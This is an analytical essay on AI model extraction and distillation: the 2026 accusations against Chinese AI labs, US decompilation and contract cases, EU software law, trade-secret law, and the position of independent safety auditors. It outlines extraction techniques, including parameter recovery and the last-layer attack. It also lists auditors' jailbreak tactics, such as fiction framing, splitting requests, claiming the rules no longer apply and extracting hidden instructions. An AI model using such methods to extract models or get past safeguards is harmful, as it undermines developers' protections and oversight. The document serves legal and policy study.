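# Legal protection against AI model extraction and its effect on safety research access

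## What is model extraction, and why can it look like a safety audit?

Model extraction means using an AI model's answers to recover what its owner withholds: the model's parameters, hidden instructions or abilities. The extractor sends questions, saves the answers and works from those, without access to the owner's files. In 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese competitors of doing this with millions of questions at a time, and they want the law to stop it. The relevant laws are trade-secret law, contract law, the rules against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the statutes against computer hacking, all of which were developed before anyone sold answers from a large language model.

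Independent safety auditors, who test a model for dangerous or harmful behaviour without working for its developer, question models in bulk just as rivals do. A rule that covers rivals may well cover auditors too.

### What a customer can see

The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), keep those models on servers they control and sell access. Business customers usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program exchange messages with the model. The customer opens an account, accepts the terms of service and receives a key, a long password that the program attaches to every request. When the program sends a prompt, the owner's server checks the key, runs the model, sends back text and adds a small charge to the bill. A person can send one request by hand or write a script that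 sends 100,000.

Most of what makes the model work stays with its developer. The most valuable part is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a leading model's weights file takes up several terabytes, and called such models the companies' "crown jewels". Anyone who copies the weights file can run and modify the model without repeating any of the training.

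The customer does not see the training code or the training data either, and usually does not see any standing instructions that the owner or an app maker places ahead of the customer's prompt. Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer, and owners often withhold it. Google typically gives users a summary of it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

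### Three kinds of extraction

The most common kind of model extraction is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure formally. The extractor picks N prompts, x₁ to x_N, within some budget, sends them to the target model M and records each answer M(xᵢ). They then train a second model, M′, to minimize the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)), where L measures how far the copy's answer is from the original's. They often start with a smaller model that already works and adjust it.

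Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Originally, the "student" model learned from the probabilities that the "teacher" model assigned to every possible answer, not only the right one. The term now also covers training on plain text answers, training on reasoning traces where the distiller can get them, and using the stronger model as a judge to score the weaker one's attempts (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

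Distillation is not wrongful in itself. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. The distiller gets examples of a model's behaviour on the subjects they asked about and still has to train a model of their own, so "stealing a model" overstates what they get. Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot take a model wholesale.

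Recovering a model's parameters is closer to algebra than to teaching. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it on services run by Amazon and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Logistic regression, for example, is a simple model that weighs d features of its input and returns a probability p. The quantity ln(p/(1−p)) equals a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so there are d+1 unknown numbers. Each query gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d+1 well-chosen queries recover the whole model.

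Large language models are harder to extract. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues targeted only the last layer, which turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of the many thousands of word fragments in the model's vocabulary. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the score lists can vary in only h independent directions, no matter how many prompts are sent. The researchers rebuilt full score lists from the probabilities that the API returned, counted the directions to find h, and computed the layer itself up to a change of coordinates. They did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

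The attack extracted only one layer out of many, and it depended on the API returning numerical scores. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards. Zhao and colleagues still consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. The attack is the best-known parameter extraction from a commercial language model, and it was in effect an audit. Carlini's team were security researchers who warned the affected companies, got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers and deleted the data when they had finished.

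The third target is the hidden instructions. An app maker may have spent months writing the text that tells a general model how to behave as, say, a tax adviser. An extractor can try to get the model to repeat that text, or can collect many answers and work backwards to a prompt that produces similar ones. Either way, the extractor gets about a page of text, possibly inexact, and none of the model's abilities. Zhao and colleagues also class the recovery of memorised training examples as extraction, but that is mainly a privacy problem and has not been the subject of the 2026 disputes.

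### The accusations of 2026

Three American companies spoke publicly about model extraction in February. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, getting around its access restrictions, and that it knew DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

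On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini show its full reasoning. Google thought the breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It did not accuse any company by name, but said that, in general, it had been disrupting private companies around the world and researchers.

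The most detailed account came on 23 February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese laboratories:

- MiniMax, over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and the use of software tools
- Moonshot AI, over 3.4 million, aimed at much the same abilities plus data analysis and computer vision
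- DeepSeek, over 150,000, aimed at reasoning and at having Claude grade answers against a rubric

Anthropic said it was highly confident in the attributions. It had matched technical data from the requests to the laboratories, and in some cases to individual staff. It had also checked the timing of MiniMax's queries against the company's public product plans.

Anthropic made a larger claim on 10 June, when it wrote to two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had run more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company, and Alibaba did not immediately respond.

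On 22 July the US government took up the accusation itself, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, to build its own Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot had not answered a request for comment when *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported the claim. A day later a Moonshot employee, writing for himself, joked that the firm must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 appeared on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that reply and the views of outside experts who called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

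The 15-day defence is weaker than it sounds. Customers could use Fable before Anthropic switched it off worldwide, which AsiaOne reported followed US restrictions on 12 June, and it returned on 1 July. A distiller can also train a nearly finished model on another model's answers. But the weakness of this defence doesn't make up for the evidence that Kratsios left out.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and its spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral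 technique American companies also use. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) wrote that the agencies had given no evidence.

Sources disagree about how much the accused companies gained from distillation. The agencies described it as the core of the companies' development strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that the evidence for Chinese distillation was strong, but that it was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason these companies keep pace. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, even though it had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's report. This point is fair but not decisive, because Anthropic could count only exchanges with Claude, and OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek without giving a number. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing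 Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

### What an owner would like to protect

A model's owner might want legal protection for its weights, code, hidden instructions, reasoning traces and outputs. Distillation takes the outputs, and the reasoning traces if the distiller can get them, but not the weights or the code. It is disputed whether anyone has obtained the traces. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, while Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers have obtained full non-public reasoning.

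Copyright gives a model's owner little protection over its outputs. It requires a human author, as a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, one of several cases that Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* discusses. An output with enough human contribution can qualify, but the contributor will usually be the customer who wrote the prompt, not the company that owns the model. Copyright also does not protect methods. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a court refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu structure because it was a method of operation, and a model's way of working through a problem looks more like a method than a creative work. The cost of training a model does not give its owner a copyright either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* that hard work alone is not enough.

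The hidden instructions are a partial exception because employees write them, so copyright may cover their wording. But a distiller who wants the model's abilities has little use for that wording.

Patents cover functional inventions, so a company could patent a model design or a training method. A rival who used the patented method would infringe even without copying anything. But a distiller does not use the method that produced a model just by collecting the model's answers, and Sokhansanj notes that the leading laboratories have not claimed patent infringement. These companies are also reluctant to seek patents because applicants must publish enough detail for other engineers to reproduce the invention, and the companies mostly prefer to keep their methods secret.

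Model owners therefore look for legal claims based on how the distiller obtained the answers. Their terms of service commonly forbid customers to use the answers to train competing models.

### What auditors do

An auditor wants to know how often a model does something it should not, such as helping with a weapon, giving dangerous medical advice or treating people differently by race. The auditor learns very little from asking a question once, because the same model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

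Auditors need to send many requests to find rare faults. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, the chance of missing the fault in n independent tries is 0.999ⁿ, and an auditor needs about 3,000 tries to bring that chance below 5%. They then need to repeat the test for other topics, languages and wordings. So auditors write templates, use a script to fill in the blanks and send the requests in bulk.

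Auditors use many of these queries to try to elicit forbidden output. They disguise a harmful request as fiction, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or tell the model that its rules no longer apply. They may ask the model to explain its reasoning to see whether the stated reasons fit the answer. They may also try to uncover the hidden instructions to learn whether a fault comes from the model or from text an app maker added. Some use several accounts because a provider may treat free and paying users, or adults and teenagers, differently.

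An audit can produce tens of thousands of answers, so auditors often have people label a sample and then train a small classifier to sort the rest into harmful and harmless. Under the plain definition this is already distillation, or close to it, because the auditor trains one model on the outputs of another. Toner told the Senate that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, and that people in the field largely accept this as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. This acceptance is only a custom, which a model's owner can stop observing.

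### A rival and an audit group

In a hypothetical case, a rival company and a university audit group each send 200,000 structured queries to the same model, spread over several accounts. Neither breaks into a server or sees the weights. The company uses the answers to train a competing model. The audit group publishes how often the model failed its tests and trains a small harm detector on the answers.

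Either the group or the company could realistically send 200,000 prompts. The group might write 500 forbidden requests in 40 wordings each and send every version ten times, which makes 200,000. That is more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and about twice the size of the campaign that Google described. The company also sends some forbidden requests, because it wants its model to learn when to refuse as well as how to answer. Both ask the model to explain its reasoning.

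According to Anthropic, the signs of a distillation attack are large volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. The audit group's prompts clearly show the first two. They might not show the third if they focus on weapons and self-harm while the company's focus on programming, but that is a matter of degree. Anthropic also looks for prompts that draw out step-by-step reasoning, and some of the group's prompts do that. The main difference between the two is how they use the answers, which the owner can't see because it happens after the answers have left the API. Anthropic identified the particular companies it accused partly through evidence about who was sending the prompts. An owner who knows that a university is behind the accounts can also tell the two apart, but university credentials are no longer enough. Anthropic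 has tightened its checks on education accounts and security research programmes because they were among the routes that fraudsters used most.

Companies are therefore likely to mistake some audits for extraction. Toner warned that many of the measures they might take against distillation would also flag legitimate activity. The audit group would at least know if its account were blocked. But the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect malicious distillation to alter their models' replies subtly, making them less useful as training material. If a company did that to the audit group, the group couldn't tell, and it would publish failure rates for a version of the model that ordinary customers never use.

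## What did the decompilation cases decide about studying a product to build a rival?

The closest precedents for the dispute over model extraction concern video games. In the 1980s and 1990s, software companies took apart other companies' programs to find out how they worked, then sold competing products. US appeals courts mostly allowed this under copyright law, but later let sellers forbid it by contract. Anyone who uses a model through an API has accepted a contract.

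Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, but companies usually sell it as object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Decompilation, which the courts also call disassembly, turns object code back into something close to source code, and it always requires copying the program. Copyright forbids copying the code, but section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes the method behind it from protection. So an engineer who decompiles a program to learn its unprotected method has to copy protected code.

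### Copying Sega's games to learn how the console worked

Accolade, a computer game maker, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered taking a licence, but Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Accolade instead bought a console and three Sega cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console and printed out the games' code. Its engineers looked for what the games had in common, then loaded the code back into a computer and altered it to see what happened. They wrote a manual describing what a cartridge needed to do, which by their account contained none of Sega's code. Accolade used the manual to make its own games run on the Genesis. It later added one piece of Sega's code, a header, because Sega's newest console checked for it before running a game. The header was 20 to 25 bytes long, in games of at least 500,000 bytes.

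Sega sued and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted it in an opinion by Judge Reinhardt, *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992). He rejected Accolade's argument that only the finished product mattered, because the printouts and computer files were copies too. But he found that they were fair use, the US defence that excuses some unauthorised copying after a court weighs four factors:

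- Purpose of the use: Accolade meant to make money, but it copied the code only to learn what the console required, and it did its own creative work. The public also got more games to choose from.
- Nature of the work: a program contains functional parts that nobody can examine without copying, so it gets less protection than a traditional literary work.
- Amount copied: Accolade copied whole programs. This counted against it, but only slightly, because its final use of the code was so limited.
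- Effect on the market: Accolade competed with Sega without replacing any particular Sega game. A sports fan might well buy both *Mike Ditka Power Football* and Sega's *Joe Montana Football*.

Sega also complained that Accolade was a "free rider" on the time and money Sega had spent. Reinhardt answered that copyright does not reward effort alone, and that a company wanting a monopoly over how its product works must meet the stricter standards of patent law. He held that decompilation is fair use when it is the only way to reach the unprotected parts of a program and the copier has a legitimate reason to want them. Sega could still sue over the finished games if they contained its protected code.

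### Why Atari lost

Nintendo's console used a program called 10NES to block unauthorised games. The program ran on one chip in the console and another in each authorised cartridge, and the console would not run a game until the cartridge's chip sent the right signal. Atari Games tried to work out the signal by monitoring the two chips. It then stripped the chips with chemicals and read the code under a microscope, but could not decipher enough of it. In December 1987 it gave up and took a licence, which limited it to five new Nintendo games a year.

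Early in 1988 Atari's lawyer asked the US Copyright Office for the copy of the 10NES source code in its files. The lawyer falsely stated that Atari was being sued for infringement and needed the code for its defense. Atari used the source code to correct mistakes in its own transcription and then wrote Rabbit, a program that unlocked the console.

In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1992), Judge Rader agreed that reverse engineering object code to find its unprotected ideas is fair use, and he did not object to Atari's work on chips it rightfully possessed. But he held that only someone with an authorised copy can use the defence. Atari's copy of the source code from the Copyright Office was unauthorised, so neither it nor any copy Atari made from it could be fair use. The court upheld an injunction against Atari.

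Atari might have lost even if it had obtained its copy of Nintendo's code honestly. Rabbit shut down when it received a wrong message, though it didn't need to do this to unlock the console. It also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own chip in 1987. Rader took both features as evidence that Atari had copied Nintendo's code and not just learned its method. He refused to protect the idea of unlocking a console with a stream of data, but he protected Nintendo's particular arrangement of instructions because a programmer could have produced such a stream in many other ways.

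### Replacing the console itself

Accolade's customers still needed a Sega console, but Connectix sold a substitute for the console itself. Its program, Virtual Game Station, let people play Sony PlayStation games on a Macintosh. Connectix's engineers developed it by buying a PlayStation, extracting the BIOS (the built-in program that operates the console) from its chip, running the BIOS on their own computers and observing the signals it sent. They decompiled parts of the BIOS when observation was not enough. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

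The Ninth Circuit again found fair use in *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation* (2000). Judge Canby called Connectix's product "modestly transformative" because it let people play games in new places and its code was entirely new. He accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but he regarded Connectix as a legitimate competitor and said that copyright did not give Sony control of the market for devices that play its games.

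Sony argued that Connectix had copied the BIOS more often than necessary, since each computer made a fresh copy whenever an engineer switched it on. Canby held that the method had to be necessary, but that the engineers could use it as many times as they liked. He also rejected the trial judge's distinction between "studying" a program and "using" it to develop a rival.

One Connectix engineer had downloaded a copy of the BIOS from the internet. Canby held that this copy had played a minimal role, if any, and that Sony could seek damages for it but could not use it to stop sales. Atari had done something similar, but its copy had helped it break the lock. The two decisions suggest that a wrongly obtained copy defeats a fair use defense when the final product depends on it, though neither court stated the rule in those terms.

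### Contracts that forbid reverse engineering

A company that cannot stop decompilation through copyright can ask its customers to promise not to do it. Vault, which made copy-protected diskettes, put such a promise in its licence. Quaid analysed Vault's protection program anyway and sold a tool that defeated it. A Louisiana statute allowed software licences to ban decompilation. In *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software, Ltd.* (1988), Judge Reavley held that federal law preempted, or displaced, that part of the statute because it conflicted with section 117 of the Copyright Act. Section 117 lets the owner of a copy of a program copy or adapt it as an essential step in using it, or to keep a backup.

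Quaid therefore won, but on narrow grounds. The trial judge had called the licence a contract of adhesion, one the customer must take or leave, and had ruled that it was enforceable only if the Louisiana statute was valid. The appeals court did not have to decide how to treat a licence that was valid under ordinary state contract law.

That question arose in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), which Open Casebook's *Reverse Engineering* reprints. Harold Bowers sold add-ons for engineering design software under a shrink-wrap licence, a standard contract packed with the product, which banned all reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, obtained copies, scheduled two weeks to analyse them and released a revised product with many of the same features. It also had the same odd menu labels, "flat" and "cylindric", instead of the industry-standard "linear" and "circular". A jury awarded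 Bowers $3.8 million for breach of contract.

Rader, who had written the Atari opinion, also wrote this one and upheld the award. The Copyright Act displaces only state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. A contract claim is different because it also requires both sides to have agreed, and it binds only them. Decompilation was still fair use, but a customer could give up that freedom by contract. Rader added that a customer might choose to break the promise and pay damages, since the damages for merely learning unprotected code would arguably be minimal.

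Judge Dyk dissented on this point alone. According to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reaffirms Copyright Does Not Preempt Contract Claim*, he was concerned that state law could now extensively undermine federal copyright law. He had good reason to be, because a licence that comes with every copy of a program binds every buyer, and in practice differs little from a right against the whole world.

The Eighth Circuit followed the majority two years later. Blizzard, a games company, ran Battle.net, an online service where its customers could play one another. Some of them found it unreliable and wrote a free substitute, bnetd. They recorded the messages between Blizzard's games and its server to work out the format, and one of them tried to decompile a game. The three lead developers had clicked "I Agree" on terms that banned reverse engineering. Judge Smith enforced those terms against them in *Davidson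 & Associates v. Jung* (2005).

Smith quoted Dyk's dissent to show that people may contract away fair use "if the contract is freely negotiated". Users who click "I Agree" don't negotiate the terms, so the quotation supports the volunteers at least as well as it supports Blizzard. The ruling is also narrower than it may seem, because the volunteers conceded at oral argument that the only remaining preemption question was whether the contract claims conflicted with a statutory exception for interoperability.

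### The interoperability exception

That exception is section 1201(f) of the copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 along with the general ban on bypassing technical locks. Interoperability means that two programs can exchange information and use what they exchange. Smith listed four things that the volunteers had to show in order to rely on the exception:

- They had lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of the program.
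- The information they were after had not been readily available to them.
- Their sole purpose was to find and analyse what an independently created program needed in order to work with other programs.
- The bypassing did not amount to infringement.

They failed on the last condition. Battle.net checked that each game had a valid key that nobody else was using. The bnetd server answered "okay" to every key, so people with pirated games could play on it. Smith therefore held that the exception did not apply.

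His reasoning is brief and open to objection. It relied on copies that players had pirated rather than on anything the volunteers had put into their server. Blizzard had never disclosed how it validated keys, so the volunteers had no obvious way to turn pirates away. Still, under this ruling, a developer of a compatible product can lose the exception if the product also admits people the lock was meant to exclude.

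### What contracts cannot take away in the EU

EU law starts from a similar principle. Under the Software Directive, adopted in 1991 and reissued in 2009, copyright does not cover the ideas and principles behind a program. Anyone with the right to use a copy may observe, study and test how it works while running it in the ways they are entitled to. They may also decompile it, but only where this is indispensable for making an independently created program interoperable, and they may not use the results to write a program with substantially similar code. The big difference from US law is that Article 8 voids any contract term that removes these rights.

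The Court of Justice of the EU applied the right to observe in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). World Programming wrote software that could run programs customers had written for SAS's statistics system. It bought SAS's learning edition and studied how the software behaved, without decompiling it or seeing the source code. The court held that copyright in a program does not protect its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. It also held that SAS could not use the licence to stop a customer from studying the program during acts the licence allowed, such as loading and running it.

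SAS sued over the same conduct in the United States and won. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit upheld a ruling that World Programming had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering. It left in place a judgment of about $79 million, which was also based on a jury's finding of fraud.

In *Top System v. Belgian State* (2021), a Belgian government office had decompiled part of a program to disable a faulty function. The Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors without meeting the conditions that apply to decompiling for interoperability. The contract can set how errors are corrected, for example by requiring the seller to do it, but it cannot prohibit correction altogether. The purchaser may not use the decompiled code for any other purpose.

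### How far the cases fit an AI model

The courts' refusal to protect function applies well to distillation. A distiller learns what a model does by watching it, and none of these courts held that copyright lets a company stop a rival from learning what its program does. A distiller also takes less than Accolade did, because it never sees the code. Reinhardt noted that engineers often don't need to decompile a program whose workings show on the screen, and a model's answers are visible in the same way. Copyright law also seems to have little reason to treat 200,000 questions differently from 200, since Connectix was allowed to copy a program every time an engineer switched on a computer.

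The cases match API access less well on possession. Accolade and Connectix studied things they had bought, and Sega could not take its cartridges back. An API customer owns no copy of the model, and the developer can cut off access at any time. Several legal rights are also in doubt for that customer, because section 117 protects the owner of a copy, and section 1201(f) and the EU right to observe both require a right to use one. A European API customer therefore cannot safely assume that Article 8 cancels the provider's terms. The closest match is the case that the bnetd volunteers lost, since part of their work was studying a remote server by recording its messages.

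Fair use is also a defence to copyright infringement, which the developer probably can't claim against a distiller. Accolade needed the defence because it had copied Sega's programs, whereas a distiller copies only answers, in which the developer rarely has any copyright. The distiller benefits from this, but the Sega decision offers it little protection against the claims a developer is likely to bring, such as breach of contract. Trade-secret law has a separate rule on reverse engineering.

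The last difference is what the copier is trying to build. Accolade's games made the Genesis more useful, and Connectix's customers still needed Sony's games. A distiller wants a model that does the same work as the original without depending on it. AI companies do pursue interoperability. For example, some accept requests in OpenAI's format so that customers can switch without rewriting their programs, but this doesn't require training on another model's answers.

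If a developer did have a copyright claim, the result would be uncertain. Reinhardt wrote that taking over the market for the original might outweigh every other factor, but that merely entering the market for similar works would not. A distiller would say that it had only entered the market for language models, and that its weights are new, as Connectix's code was. The developer would reply that Accolade's engineers learned an interface and then did their own creative work, whereas a distiller trains its model to give the same answers as the original. The developer has the better argument on this point, because the whole aim of the training is to imitate those answers.

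### The rival company and the audit group

In the running example, the copyright cases allow the rival company to study the model's 200,000 answers to learn what it can do. If the rival's own model repeated the original's peculiar mistakes, they would be evidence of copying, as the menu labels were in Bowers's case. But that evidence helps the original's owner only if the copying violated a right the owner holds.

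The contract is the bigger danger for the company, because Bowers and Davidson both count against it if it accepted terms that forbid training a competing model. If it also opened its accounts under false names, its conduct would closely resemble Atari's, though Atari used a false statement to get an unauthorised copy of a protected program and the company would get only answers. A judge might still have little sympathy for the company.

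The university audit group has a stronger case under fair use. Research and criticism are among the purposes the statute names, and a published failure rate does not replace anyone's product. For most of its work, though, the group doesn't need fair use either, because there is no copying to excuse. The exception is the hidden instructions, whose wording copyright may cover. If the group got the model to repeat them, it could rely on the Sega decision, provided it had no other way to find out why the model misbehaved. In the Atari case, Rader warned that copying must not exceed what is necessary for understanding, so the group would be safer quoting the lines that cause the fault than publishing the whole text.

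Good intentions help much less against a contract claim. The bnetd volunteers gave their program away and still lost. If the terms ban reverse engineering, the group could breach them by sending the same queries as the company. It would probably owe much less, because Rader thought the damages for merely learning something unprotected were arguably minimal, whereas a successful competitor might have to pay for lost sales. But the group would still have to pay lawyers to defend a suit, and the owner could close the group's accounts halfway through the audit without suing.

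## Can trade-secret law reach copying through an API?

In June 2026, when the New York Times asked the litigator Sarah Tishler about distillation, courts had not yet decided whether it breaks US trade-secret law (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). Trade-secret law could suit AI companies because they already keep most of what they know about their models secret. It protects methods and data that copyright leaves out, and an owner doesn't have to register or publish anything. But the law has long let competitors discover a secret by studying a product, and a distiller works only from answers that the owner sends out.

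### What the owner has to prove

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets owners sue in federal court. Most state laws are similar. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, an owner has to prove four things:

- The information is secret, meaning that competitors don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
- It has economic value because it is secret.
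- The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The defendant misappropriated it. This means acquiring it by improper means, or using or disclosing it without consent, while at least having reason to know of the wrongdoing.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage, but not "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". A trade-secret owner that wins can get an injunction and damages for its losses and the defendant's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously.

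Model owners might try to get around the exclusion for reverse engineering by arguing that customers have a duty not to use what they learn to train competing models. A person can also misappropriate a secret by using it after acquiring it in circumstances that created a duty to limit its use, and owners could say that their terms of service create such a duty, even if the distiller was reverse engineering. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, calls it an open question whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California held that breaking a software licence's ban on reverse engineering did not, although that was a ruling on state law. The duty also has to concern a trade secret, so if a model's answers are not secret, a promise to limit their use creates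 only a contractual duty.

### Why the law allows reverse engineering

In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court held that federal patent law did not override Ohio's trade-secret law. A division of Kewanee had spent more than $1 million learning to grow large crystals for detecting radiation. Some of its employees left for Bicron, a new competitor, which grew a crystal of the same size within a year. Bicron argued that Ohio's law conflicted with patent law, which rewards inventors only if they publish their inventions. Chief Justice Burger disagreed, because a trade secret gives its owner much less protection than a patent does. It does not stop others from inventing the same thing or from reverse engineering it, which he described as "starting with the known product and working backward". An inventor with a patentable idea therefore still has good reason to apply for a patent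 and publish.

Florida made it illegal to copy a boat hull by casting a mould from it. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the US Supreme Court struck this law down because it gave the makers of unpatented hulls something much like a patent. The ABA's *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017) notes that the Court has called reverse engineering an "essential part of innovation".

The same reasoning applies with some force to AI. If a company could keep its model secret and also forbid everyone to learn from how it behaves, it would have stronger protection than a patent holder, whose rights expire after about 20 years. But these cases don't settle the question, because both concerned the limits of state law and the DTSA is federal. Thunder Craft also copied a hull that Bonito had sold on the open market, whereas AI companies do not sell copies of their best models.

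### Are a model's answers secret?

Weights and unpublished training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, but a distiller gets only the model's answers. Sokhansanj argues that an owner can hardly call these answers secret when it sends them to anyone with an account. He thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained material that ordinary customers cannot get, such as complete reasoning traces or the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

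Parameter extraction fits the statute better, because the extractor ends up with numbers that the owner keeps secret. When Tramèr's team recovered simple models from BigML's service in 2016, the company replied that intellectual property law was an important disincentive to such theft. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues objected in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) that BigML had assumed this without proof, though they thought some models might qualify as trade secrets if their owners took reasonable precautions. Even then, an extractor who works back from a model's answers to its parameters by solving equations is doing almost exactly what Burger described.

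Tishler sets out a broader theory, in which the secret is the whole of what the model learned in training. The owner spent billions of dollars to produce it and offered it only through controlled access, so a distiller is extracting something the owner decided not to release. The theory explains the owner's grievance, but it doesn't fit the statute well. The distiller never learns the original model's weights. A plaintiff also has to identify the information it wants to protect, and skill at programming is hard to describe as information.

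The owner could instead claim that the answers are a trade secret as a collection. No ordinary customer receives millions of a model's answers, so a rival that gathers them by deception arguably gets something no honest customer has. The best authority for this argument is a case about life insurance quotes.

### The insurance quotes in *Compulife v. Newman*

Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices using an encrypted database of insurers' rates, some of which it receives before they are public. Anyone could also get unlimited free quotes on its website without accepting any terms. Four competitors were involved in a scheme to collect these quotes with a script. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues, 2024), written by lawyers for one of the competitors, puts the traffic at more than 800,000 requests in four days, or about two a second.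 The script collected between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes for two postal areas, one in New York and one in Florida. The competitors used the quotes on their own websites, and Compulife's sales fell.

The first trial judge held that the quotes could not be secret because each was publicly available. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that ruling in 2020, holding that a collection can be secret even if every item in it is public. Compulife had let anyone take as many quotes "as is humanly possible", but a program can take far more than a person can. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, called this the first federal appeals decision in more than five years to expand liability for web scraping. After a second trial, the judge found that the competitors had used improper means. The Eleventh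 Circuit upheld that finding in 2024, along with about $184,000 in damages and twice that amount in punitive damages.

Both appeal rulings relied on *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970). Photographers had flown over a du Pont chemical plant under construction and taken pictures that could reveal its secret process. They broke no aviation rule, but the court held that du Pont did not have to put a roof over a building site to protect its secret. Thomson Reuters (2024) describes the case as the most famous example of lawful conduct that becomes improper in the circumstances.

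Diaz and colleagues object that the DTSA's definition of "improper means" excludes every "lawful means of acquisition", so a court should not call a lawful method improper. They also point out that *Christopher* is much older than the statute. This is a strong objection. The Eleventh Circuit could reply that a method isn't lawful if it breaks trade-secret law, but then the exclusion would not help decide which methods break it.

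### How far the ruling fits distillation

A model's owner has a stronger case on deception than Compulife had. The scrapers didn't need accounts to use the website, though one of the group had separately lied to Compulife to get its software. Anthropic's accusations involve tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Lee also writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the original model.

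The other differences mostly favour the distiller. Compulife's database existed before anyone scraped it, and the scrapers copied part of it. A language model has no table of answers to copy. Most of the collection of questions and answers doesn't exist until a customer writes the questions and pays for the replies, so the customer arguably creates it. Compulife also built its website for people, which let the court infer that it had not agreed to unlimited use by bots. AI companies, by contrast, build their APIs for programs and charge by volume.

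The 2024 opinion also rests on the narrower point that these scrapers had copied the order of Compulife's copyrighted code, without which their requests would not have worked. Judge Brasher, who wrote the opinion, accepted that scraping can be perfectly legitimate. A customer who follows an API's published format does no comparable copying.

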